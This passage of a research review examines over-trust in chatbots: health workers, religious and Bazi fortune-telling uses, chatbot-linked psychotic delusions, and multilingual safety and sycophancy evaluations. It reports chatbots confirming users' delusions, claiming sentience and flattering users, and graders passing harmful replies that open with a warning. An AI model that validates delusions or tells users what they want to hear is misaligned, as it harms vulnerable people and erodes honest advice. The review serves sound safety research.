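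Low AI literacy is still a plausible reason why some ASHAs thought AI was infallible, and it could help explain why CNTI's interviewees behaved similarly in two countries. Few of those interviewees knew much about how chatbots work, and many assumed that a chatbot had "read" and understood the pages it linked to. But knowing the subject may protect people more than knowing about AI. CNTI's interviewees noticed missing or outdated news when they already knew the story. An experienced ASHA said she would catch a wrong instruction about routine matters because she had seen them first-hand. More experienced ASHAs followed wrong advice less often, although the difference was not statistically significant.

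Tully and colleagues did not try to change anyone's AI literacy, so they can't show that AI literacy causes the difference in receptivity. To test this, researchers could teach a random half of a group of ASHAs how chatbots make mistakes, then show the whole group the same correct and incorrect advice. If inexperience is the problem, the training should reduce acceptance of incorrect advice without reducing acceptance of correct advice.

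Companies have a commercial reason not to provide such training. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI may make it less appealing, and suggest that marketing to people with low AI literacy could promote "an aura of magic". They also say companies should not exploit these customers.

### When human help is worse

Accepting AI advice can be reasonable if the human alternative is slow, expensive or biased. One ASHA told Wadhwa and colleagues that her supervisor was often a few kilometers away and that she rarely had phone reception at work. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100.

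Suppose an ASHA's supervisor is right 95% of the time but is available for only half of her questions, and she is right 60% of the time on her own. Without a chatbot, she gets

(0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 77.5%

of her decisions right. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, she would do better to follow it on everything than to go without it. But she would do better still, at 87.5%, if she asked the supervisor whenever possible and used the chatbot the rest of the time. A shortage of human advice justifies relying on a chatbot when nobody else is available. It doesn't justify a faith in AI that leads people to stop asking anyone else.

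Poor human advice can also lead people to reject good advice from AI. Raghunath and colleagues cite research in which up to 45% of prescriptions at 13 Indian hospitals did not follow standard recommendations. In another study, 61% of outpatients received injections, though only 5% to 10% needed them. A chatbot that follows the guidelines could improve on this care. But the people in Bangalore had learned from their doctors what treatment to expect, and most preferred the chatbot that made the same mistakes.

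Even a chatbot that is more accurate than the average supervisor could spread its errors more widely. Supervisors in different districts make different mistakes, so most errors stay local. If all of India's ASHAs used the same chatbot, one wrong answer about a vaccine could affect villages across the country.

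## Chatbots used as spiritual guides, oracles and deities

People use chatbots for religious purposes in four main ways. Some look up scripture, some ask for counsel, some have their fortunes told, and a few treat the chatbot itself as sacred. Only the last always counts as mystification, because someone who prays to ChatGPT must believe something unusual about it. Someone who asks it where the Quran discusses inheritance is using it as a search tool.

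A person can ask a Krishna chatbot a question without believing that Krishna will answer it, but news stories can blur this distinction. *OMG! AI’ve Got A Godly Advice* (Coutinho, 2026), for example, describes people who "blindly turn to AI deities for divine intervention" through services such as Ask Krishna and Ask Hanuman.

### Looking up scripture

Developers have made scripture chatbots for several religions. *Prompts and Prayers* (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, 2026) lists QuranGPT, Gita GPT, Robo Rabbi and Catechism Bot, among others. Services for Muslims range from state-backed projects to open-source ones, according to *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026).

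Over-trust is easier to detect when a chatbot quotes scripture than in other religious uses, because the quote can be checked against the text. Ask AiDeen, part of the app Muslim Pro, cites the Quran and hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), although its makers don't reveal which model it runs on. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* lists no cited sources for IslamicGPT or for Maarifa AI, which offers spiritual guidance during Ramadan. But citations protect only the users who look them up, and most of CNTI's interviewees in India and the United States took the mere presence of links as proof.

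Ask AiDeen also gives guidance in the style of a fatwa, which raises stronger objections than a search for verses does. A ruling has to fit the individual case, and the schools of Islamic law differ on many points. If a husband asks whether his angry words amounted to a divorce, a scholar can find out exactly what he said and in what state of mind, and is accountable for the ruling. A chatbot may answer the question as typed, without mentioning that another school would rule differently.

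Al-Turki and colleagues' Saudi respondents seemed to accept this distinction, since they preferred to have a scholar confirm AI's answers. Product names such as SheikhGPT and Shaykh.AI can obscure it by giving chatbots marketed to young Muslims the title of a religious teacher.

### Asking for counsel

In Hinduism, a chatbot that gives counsel takes on the role of a guru. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) explains that Hindus traditionally consider a guru necessary for reaching moksha, or release from the cycle of birth, death and rebirth. A guru is supposed to do more than pass on information. *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI* (Anis, 2026) quotes Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, who thinks AI may help with information and insight but "can’t actually transmit spirituality".

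Some gurus are less worried and offer AI versions of their own teachings. Jaggi Vasudev, an Indian guru known as Sadhguru, has launched an app, Miracle of the Mind, with an AI feature that uses a database of his teachings to answer questions. In California, the self-help teacher Deepak Chopra offers a similar "Digital Deepak". Followers may trust the answers because they trust the teacher, even when the software combines his statements into advice he never gave.

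On GitaGPT, a free Indian service, AI avatars of the god Krishna give personal advice based on the Bhagavad Gita. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, told the Associated Press that he trusts it because it is based on the word of God, and asked, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But a language model writes the advice, and the scripture is only its source material. In the Gita, Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives, and commentators have interpreted this passage in many ways. A user who is feuding with his brother needs to know about those interpretations. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, argues more broadly that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it.

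Sahu's reasoning clearly illustrates how a text's authority can pass to a machine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) similarly warns that users may grant spiritual legitimacy to purely statistical systems. But Sahu is the founder, and his confidence doesn't show what his users believe.

The best argument for these services is that they give people access to advice without judgment. Kripa Vaidyanathan, a yoga instructor in Chennai, arranged for her grieving sister to meet a well-known guru after Vaidyanathan's 27-year-old niece died in a car crash. He told the sister that karma had caused the death and that she should use the opportunity to connect with her inner nature. The family found it easier to get peace of mind from ChatGPT. They have since found a compassionate guru, but he has limited time. Sahu adds that many gurus want money. Bucar thinks people see chatbots as less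 biased and less likely to do harm because they distrust religious institutions, partly over sexual abuse scandals.

These are good reasons to consult a chatbot, but they don't show that its answers are right. A chatbot that never judges its users may also never disagree with them. Agreement may be what a bereaved mother needs, but a man who thinks God wants him to leave his wife should probably hear an objection.

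Christians make similar arguments. *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) presents an essay by Marcos Cruz, a 17-year-old Catholic who helps lead a youth group. Cruz writes that a chatbot is never irritable and is available when someone lies awake wondering whether God exists. He thinks it sometimes helps, but fears that his generation will mistake "the doorway for the room". He cites a survey by the Barna Group, a research firm, in which roughly two in five members of Generation Z said that spiritual advice from AI is as reliable as a pastor's.

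In a poll of readers of the magazine *U.S. Catholic*, 38% had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. 16% would be comfortable telling a chatbot something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, and 72% would not. Readers chose whether to answer, so the poll can't show how common any of this is among Catholics.

The Vatican's warnings go further than Cruz's. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns against turning to AI for a fulfillment that people can find only in God, and calls putting a human artifact in God's place idolatry. It adds that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it seems to speak. This objection to worshipping a chatbot doesn't rule out using one to find a passage in the catechism. In 2019 the ethics commission of the Southern Baptist Convention, a large American Protestant body, also rejected assigning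 human worth, dignity or moral agency to any technology.

Cheres and colleagues describe church experiments with AI, including an AI Jesus in a Swiss church and a Lutheran service in Germany in which ChatGPT preached and recited prayers through an avatar. They report that many believers online think a machine cannot have divine inspiration or a pastor's empathy, while supporters accept AI help with sermons and routine questions if people remain in charge.

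In Japan, researchers at Kyoto University have built BuddhaBot, which answers questions using Buddhist scriptures. Priests at Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto, consider their robot preacher, Mindar, an incarnation of Kannon, a Buddhist figure of compassion. Yet the visitors Jackson and colleagues surveyed there found Mindar less credible than a human preacher.

Chatbots may also favor some religious choices over others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examines how models respond to people thinking of changing their religion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described a move from Hinduism to the Bahá'í Faith as "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Meta's Llama 4 Maverick encouraged a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to explore their doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders. Because these answers come from different models, they illustrate the problem but don't measure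 it. How such wording affects users is still unknown.

### Fortune-telling with general chatbots in China

Researchers have studied divination with chatbots most closely in China, where people ask DeepSeek and other general-purpose models to predict their futures. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analyzed 1,045 posts on the social media platforms Xiaohongshu and Weibo and interviewed 20 users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, analyzed 23,340 comments on Xiaohongshu and interviewed 26 users and 6 professional diviners.

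Love and work were among the most common topics in both datasets. People also asked where they had left their earphones, when to buy a random prize in a video game, and what had become of a dead pet.

Users typically paste in a prompt that tells the model to act as a master of Bazi, a traditional system that reads a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Among the posts that named a method, 66% named Bazi. Li and colleagues point out that users find the answer plausible because they believe in Bazi. That belief doesn't depend on chatbots, since Chinese websites were already offering fortune-telling in the 2000s. Someone who holds it may think of the chatbot as a convenient calculator with no hidden knowledge of its own. Other prompts ask for things no calculation could give, such as one that combined Bazi, tarot and astrology and asked DeepSeek to describe the user's past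 lives and the evidence they had left on her body.

Many users have doubts. In the posts that Lin and colleagues analyzed, 36% expressed skepticism, 28% strong trust and 6% clear distrust, while the rest did not address credibility. Users often suspected that the chatbot was telling them what they wanted to hear, and 17 of the 20 interviewees noticed it doing so. Two of them expected or readily accepted this because it gave them hope.

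Users also test chatbots by repeating a question or comparing models. One user found that every prompt template on Xiaohongshu gave a different result. Many users take such differences as a reason to look for a better prompt, though they could also be a reason to doubt the whole practice.

Social media posts can make a chatbot's predictions look much more accurate than they are. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they will pass an exam, it tells them all yes, and half of them pass. If 20% of those who pass post about the prediction, but only 2% of those who fail do, readers will see 100 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, so the chatbot will seem to be right 91% of the time instead of 50%.

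Lin and colleagues had 17 interviewees rate their confidence about a future outcome before and after a chatbot reading. The ratings changed by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and five people's did not change. The researchers conclude that fortune-telling affects the timing of decisions more than their direction. But timing can matter a great deal, as when one interviewee put off resigning after a chatbot advised against quitting in 2025 and another suspended investments.

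Relying on such predictions is over-reliance, just as it is with lottery numbers, but taking comfort from the predictions need not be. One interviewee who was miserable at work consulted a chatbot and came away with the idea of treating the office as an "observation game". Office politics felt less draining afterwards, and that benefit didn't depend on any prediction coming true.

Professional diviners told Li and colleagues that chatbots lack the "spiritual power" needed for real divination. They may sincerely believe this, but they also have an income to protect, and some fortune-tellers advertise in the comments under posts about DeepSeek. Users gave much the same reasons for preferring chatbots as Vaidyanathan did in India. One user would never ask a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow, and another said that a human expects money or a favor in return. The appeal of a free,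 nonjudgmental adviser is evidently not specific to one religion or country.

The number of people who use chatbots this way is unknown. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 2.6 million monthly users for Cece, a Chinese fortune-telling app, but that doesn't count people who use DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Xiaohongshu's users are mostly young women, and they often write *xuanxue*, a broad term for mystical practices, because the platform's filters may flag "fortune-telling" as superstition. Both research teams studied Chinese social media, so their findings may not hold for Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

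### Treating the chatbot as sacred

Cheres and colleagues use the term "GPTheology" for treating ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles. On Reddit, they found people who claimed that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT, and others who talked half-jokingly of asking it for enlightenment. One person, perhaps ironically, claimed to be "ready to serve the AI Goddess, even if it means death". The researchers themselves compare a prompt to a prayer and a model's unexplained workings to the mysteries of faith.

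Their evidence shows that such talk exists but not how common it is. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six English-language forums, four of them about technology or the future, by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI". Such searches are bound to find religious language, though some of their other search phrases, such as "I ask AI for life advice", need not involve religion. They had a language model extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text, and it produced 7,857, nearly four per text. Many came from people discussing whether AI could become a god rather than worshipping one.

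The anthropologist Beth Singler studied religious talk about AI before ChatGPT existed. Her 2020 paper took its title from "blessed by the algorithm", a phrase people used online when an automated system seemed to favor them, for instance by showing their work to a large audience. Cheres and colleagues cite her as showing that some people treat algorithms as if they had divine authority. However, people may use the phrase without meaning it religiously, just as they say "bless you" after a sneeze without thinking about God. The phrase is also English, so her findings may not apply to people who talk about algorithms in Arabic or Hindi.

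Organized worship of AI is rarer still. Anthony Levandowski, a Silicon Valley engineer, founded a short-lived church called Way of the Future in 2015 to promote a godhead based on AI. In most of the Asian examples that Cheres and colleagues give, a machine represents a deity or spiritual role that people already recognized. A temple in Malaysia unveiled an AI version of the sea goddess Mazu for devotees to talk to, and a South Korean project called ShamAIn draws on shamanism. These examples don't show whether visitors believe that a goddess is speaking.

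Nobody can yet compare countries on how people use chatbots as spiritual guides, oracles or deities. Apparent differences can come from the choice of search terms. For example, someone who searched Reddit for "AI god" and Xiaohongshu for "DeepSeek *xuanxue*" might conclude that Americans worship chatbots and Chinese people use them to tell fortunes.

### Chatbots and spiritual delusions

Doctors have described patients whose delusions, some of them spiritual, seemed to grow through conversations with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a UK emergency department. She had not slept for a week, had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral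 practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and bouts of confusion, which can have physical causes, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

Other cases raise the same difficulty. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis.

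*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that fits these cases. An already vulnerable person suggests an idea, and the chatbot agrees with it or invents support for it, which encourages the person to develop it further.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Four of them felt that they had supernatural powers. Another tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unify figures from different religions. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

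These percentages describe people who had already come to harm, many of whom the researchers found through a support group, so they can't show how often chatbots behave this way with other users. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers also excluded logs in languages other than English, and only four participants gave any demographic information, so the data can't be used to compare cultures.

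### How common these conversations are

News reports can't show how common these cases are in any country, because journalists choose striking ones and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. Comparing countries by their news coverage would be even less reliable. If ten reporters look for cases in the United States and none do in Egypt, Egypt will seem to have no cases.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical center. They found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms, or about one in 7,700. In 18 of these cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. The true number is probably higher, because the search could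 find only cases where a clinician had mentioned AI in the patient's notes.

Of the 28 patients, 21 were White, four were Black and two were Asian. These numbers are too small to compare ethnic groups, and the researchers did not report religion or language. The closest equivalent elsewhere, a study of Danish psychiatric records by Olsen and colleagues, found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. Studies of patients in Denmark and the United States provide little evidence about India or Nigeria, where survey respondents report far more trust in AI.

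*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harm among ordinary users. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. In one group of these conversations, users presented themselves as prophets, shamans or divine beings, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "THIS IS REAL".

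The researchers also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, and sorted 539 such conversations by the role the user gave it. The most common role was expert or mentor. Fewer users addressed Claude as a spiritual or divine figure, with titles such as "goddess" or "Lord". Some of the 539 conversations were misclassified, because the user was giving the orders. Explicit worship appears to be very rare among Claude's users, although a person can revere a chatbot without using a title.

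Sharma and colleagues break down their main results by topic but not by country, language or religion. Their 1.5 million conversations would include about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. A country with 1% of the conversations would have only about 11 of these cases if its rate were average, so one week of data would be enough to compare only the countries with the most users. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which could repeat the analysis over more weeks.

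### When a shared belief is not a delusion

Any such comparison would also need a definition of delusion that works across cultures. Moore and colleagues quote the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Alone, this could cover much of ordinary religion. The manual's glossary therefore excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith, so a Hindu's certainty that she has lived before does not by itself count as a delusion.

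The exception covers a belief expressed in religious terms only if the person's community accepts it. A congregation may believe that God speaks to people and still be alarmed when a member stops sleeping because he believes God is dictating a new scripture to him through ChatGPT. Clinicians also consider distress, behavior and other symptoms. Many people believe in past lives, but the popularity of that belief would not explain the London girl's insomnia and hallucinations. A shared belief can also do harm without being a delusion, for example if it leads someone to stop taking a medicine.

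It is less clear how to apply the exception to new communities. If several thousand people on a forum agree that ChatGPT has awakened, they might count as a subculture, and the belief alone would not be a delusion. But people who are becoming ill can now easily find others online who share their ideas, as well as a chatbot that agrees with them.

People who classify chatbot conversations usually can't ask the user's community what it believes. Moore and colleagues counted a chatbot as endorsing a delusion if it supported beliefs that were implausible "relative to shared reality", but this definition doesn't specify who must share that reality. This matters less for their 19 participants, who had already reported harm, than it would for the general public. A South Korean woman who tells a chatbot that spirits have called her to be a shaman may be describing a vocation that people around her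 recognize. She may also be ill, and the transcript might not show whether she is. Tests such as *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviors linked to delusions, face the same problem if people use them across cultures.

Sharma and colleagues count tarot readings and overly precise claims about things nobody can know among the ways a chatbot may distort reality. A confident Bazi reading, another form of divination, would fit that description, although many of the users Lin and colleagues interviewed treated such readings as entertainment or comfort.

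Suppose 0.05% of conversations in both China and the United States involve a real delusion. Suppose also that fortune-telling makes up 1% of conversations in China and 0.1% in the United States, and that a classifier flags a tenth of it. The classifier would then report rates of

0.05% + (10% × 1%) = 0.15% in China

0.05% + (10% × 0.1%) = 0.06% in the United States.

China would appear to have two and a half times as many delusional conversations, even though the real rates were identical. Telling the classifier to ignore religion and divination would remove this error, but the classifier would then miss people like the girl in London, whose conversations about past lives and ancestors were part of what troubled her parents.

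## Whether safety evaluations carry over to other languages and populations

A classifier that mistakes fortune-telling for delusion would exaggerate the danger of chatbots in China. Safety evaluations, which test how a model behaves or how it affects users, can also miss dangers outside the languages and populations they cover. Most evaluations examine only the model's replies, usually in English. Only some models behave much the same in other languages, and even identical replies can do more harm in one place than in another.

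### From a bad reply to harm

An evaluation of harm to users has three links to examine: how often the model gives bad replies in a language, how often users there act on them, and how often acting on them leads to harm. Multiplying these rates gives the overall risk:

P(harm) = P(bad reply) × P(user acts on it | bad reply) × P(harm | user acts on it).

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people in each of two countries ask the same chatbot about a symptom that needs urgent care, and in both countries it wrongly reassures 2% of them. Doctors are harder to reach in the second country, so more people there stay home because of the answer, and a larger share of them are seriously harmed.

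| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reassured (2%) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Stay home because of the answer | 600 (30%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Come to serious harm | 60 (10%) | 300 (25%) |

An evaluation of the replies would give the chatbot the same score in both countries, although the chatbot harms 60 people in the first and 300 in the second. Its error rate in the second country would have to fall from 2% to 0.4% to reduce the number harmed there to 60.

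Real differences of this kind are plausible. For example, bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, and the effects of humanlike design may vary by country. The consequences of a response also depend on where the user is. Giving a suicidal person the number 988, the American crisis line, is appropriate in Ohio but not in Mexico.

### How far safe behavior carries over from English

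Safety researchers have mostly studied models' replies, and mostly in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Half of the papers that covered only English never named the language, so readers could easily assume their results applied to language models in general. Later reviews, such as *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), report that refusals can be less reliable in languages with less training text.

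Some of the best evidence that safe behavior carries over comes from governments. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led exercise in which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, and human annotators judged whether the replies were acceptable.

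On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English result. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other.

A gap of this size can still matter. If 90% of a model's replies are acceptable in English and 77% in another language, the share of bad replies more than doubles, from 10% to 23%. The exercise also left out flattery, delusions and emotional reliance, so a model that refuses to help with theft when asked in Korean might still encourage a lonely Korean user to depend on it. A follow-up, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covers English and eight other languages, but it concerns leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

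### Flattery in different languages

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users whether or not they are right. This can lead to over-trust, because people have less reason to check an answer that confirms what they already think.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models in 38 languages. It paired each prompt with one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, and calculated which the model was more likely to produce. All six models favored the agreeing reply more often in five languages that are nearly absent from alignment training, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used languages such as Spanish. The gap ranged from 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points and was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones.

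Poor comprehension could have distorted the results, though poor grammar could not, because the models did not write anything in this test. A model that understood no Khmer might choose between the two replies roughly at random and favor the agreeing one half the time. If it favored that reply 20% of the time in Spanish, its failure to understand Khmer would produce a 30-point gap between the languages. Random choice can't explain why several models favored agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics. However, if an agreeing reply repeats the user's words, a model may favor it because it is easier to predict.

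Two of the models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, had training aimed at particular groups of languages. They were about as sycophantic in languages such as Hindi and Tamil as in widely used ones, but much more so in Khmer and the other four. The gap can therefore be closed for some languages while remaining for others.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) found large differences even between widely used languages. They told three models that a friend held an opinion about abortion, atheism, climate change or feminism, and asked for each model's own stance. The table shows how many of the 353 opinions each model agreed with.

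| | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 160 | 63 | 62 | 37 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 73 | 29 | 42 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39 | 126 | 151 | 153 | 7 | 123 |

All three models agreed much more often in Arabic than in English, but this may not be flattery, since the prompt never gives the user's opinion. A model might agree with a criticism of atheism in Arabic because much of its Arabic training text is critical of atheism. If a model agreed with opposite opinions on the same topic, that would be better evidence of flattery.

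A model can also seem sycophantic because it doesn't know the answer. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages and then challenged their answers, such as by claiming that most people disagreed. A model that abandons a correct answer has given in to pressure, while one that swaps a wrong answer for another may have been guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common outcome was a wrong answer that the model then changed. It would probably benefit more from better knowledge than from training to resist pressure.

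Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, but it also gave in most often in that language. On questions about common misconceptions, it abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the three models, abandoned between 16% and 26% in every language.

Shah and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and found more sycophancy in languages like Khmer than in widely used ones. This is compatible with Pokharel and Agrawal's results, because they tested only widely used languages and because favoring an agreeable reply is different from giving in when challenged. But given both sets of results, flattery in another language can't be estimated by adding a fixed margin to the English figure.

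### Crisis, dependence and delusion

Tests of how chatbots treat people in distress are newer, and many cover only English. *DistressBench* (2026) tests 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which simulates conversations with adolescents, leaves other languages to future work. In 35.3% of the *DistressBench* conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it did not direct the person to all the help that clinicians had specified. English results may be especially unreliable for predicting how well models direct people to help in other languages, because the right help depends on the country.

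*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) uses Chinese crisis conversations to test LLMs, and *CompanionBench* (2026) tests 28 companion chatbots in Chinese and English. *CompanionBench* scores warmth separately from the substance of the support. Models made for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being immersive.

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Spanish on 19 measures, including whether they encouraged delusions, flattered users or fostered emotional dependence. Another model played a Mexican user. In one scenario, a woman insists she is just a little tired, but mentions she hasn't eaten for three days and has given away her cat. A separate model then scored the conversation from 1 to 10, using a guide that calls for Mexican crisis lines and lists indirect expressions of despair such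 as *quiero desaparecer* ("I want to disappear").

The three models had similar average scores (8.79, 8.63 and 8.05), but individual scores varied widely when Chacón Sartori repeated the test. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent overall, yet its score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3. With that much variation, a comparison between two languages would need about 141 conversations in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or about 35 for a two-point difference. The main comparison in *EMPATH* used one conversation per measure for each model, all in Spanish. It shows that such a test is possible, but it doesn't show whether the models are safer in English.

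### Translated tests and automated graders

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to extend it, but translation can change what a prompt tests. In the governments' exercise, some Telugu prompts still referred to people in Yokohama. The Canadian team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by the laws and customs for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the requests no longer counted as misuse. A translator working from an English sentence about suicide may also not think of the phrase a Mexican teenager would use to hint at it.

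Most large tests also use a language model to grade replies. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention this method, but only 33 of them used it to evaluate outputs in multilingual or less-resourced settings. It also found that researchers tend to over-trust these graders.

Vij and colleagues found that their automated grader disagreed with people about 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It disagreed with them about no more than 5% of the replies in English and three other languages. The grader often accepted replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

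Grading errors can hide a difference between languages or create one. Suppose a model gives bad replies 10% of the time in both English and Japanese. If the grader catches 90% of them in English but only 60% in Japanese, the measured failure rates will be 9% and 6%, and the model will look safer in Japanese.

How accurate a safety evaluation is in another language depends heavily on which model does the grading. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) had models judge which of two simulated people was more severely depressed. A small Llama model was right 84% of the time in English but only 45% in Bengali, no better than chance. GPT-4o mini was right 95% of the time in English and 92% in Bengali. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two models' judgments of depression and stigma in English and Chinese, and found that the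 language of the prompt can also shift a grader's standards.

Graders can also look less consistent than they are. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade the same answers across a total of 25 languages. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But all of the answers were correct, and when a grader accepts nearly everything, this measure can be low even if its verdicts rarely differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers in one set and had an agreement score of 0.14. At that acceptance rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance (0.9767² + 0.0233²), and a score of 0.14 means they matched about 96% of the time. The same calculation gives about 80% agreement for GPT-4o on math problems, so its verdict would differ between two languages about a fifth of the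 time.

Having people check a sample of the grades can show whether grading errors explain a gap between languages on a particular test. Aldahlawi and colleagues had two people check 50 of their grader's decisions in English and 50 in Arabic, and found no errors. The true error rate in each language is therefore probably below about 6%, too low to explain the large gap between Arabic and English. Nobody checked the grader's decisions in the other four languages.

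### Whose reactions researchers measure

Grading a reply doesn't show how people would react to it. Researchers need participants to find that out, and most recruit them in the West. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to 2022 in which people evaluated an AI system's explanations of its decisions. Of these, 99 did not report participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 had only Western (WEIRD) samples, 11 had mixed samples and 9 had only non-Western ones.

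Of the 107 studies that reported this information, 81.3% had only Western samples. Among all 206 studies, the share could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the other 99 had only Western samples, to 90%, if all of them did. Peters and Carman cite reviews that found a share of 73% to 75% in research on how people interact with computers and robots. They also found that 75 of the 107 studies stated conclusions about people or users in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Westerners.

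Safety evaluations may not carry over if people elsewhere want different explanations. In older psychological research, Americans tended to explain behavior by a person's beliefs or character, while people in India, South Korea and China referred more to social roles and circumstances. An AI system that explains its answer by what it "thinks" might therefore be more convincing to Americans. None of the 206 studies tested this.

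Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, checked an automated test, AnthroBench, against people's reactions. AnthroBench measures 14 humanlike behaviors, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have feelings, in conversations where a model plays the user. For nine of the 14, at least half the instances first appeared after the chatbot's first reply, so a single-question test would miss many of them.

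The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of these behaviors. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the version with many averaged 4 and the version with few averaged 3.25. AnthroBench can therefore help predict how human a chatbot seems, at least to participants like these, who all came from Prolific and said they were proficient in English.

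Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that norms about empathy and emotional expression vary across cultures. A chatbot with the same AnthroBench score might seem much less human where people hear sympathetic phrases as routine politeness. The experiment also didn't measure whether people believed the more humanlike chatbot or acted on what it said.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that current research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive it. Users in one country might take a chatbot's compliment as evidence that their idea is good, while users in another dismiss it as politeness, and the published sycophancy rates would be the same for both.

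### What laboratories disclose

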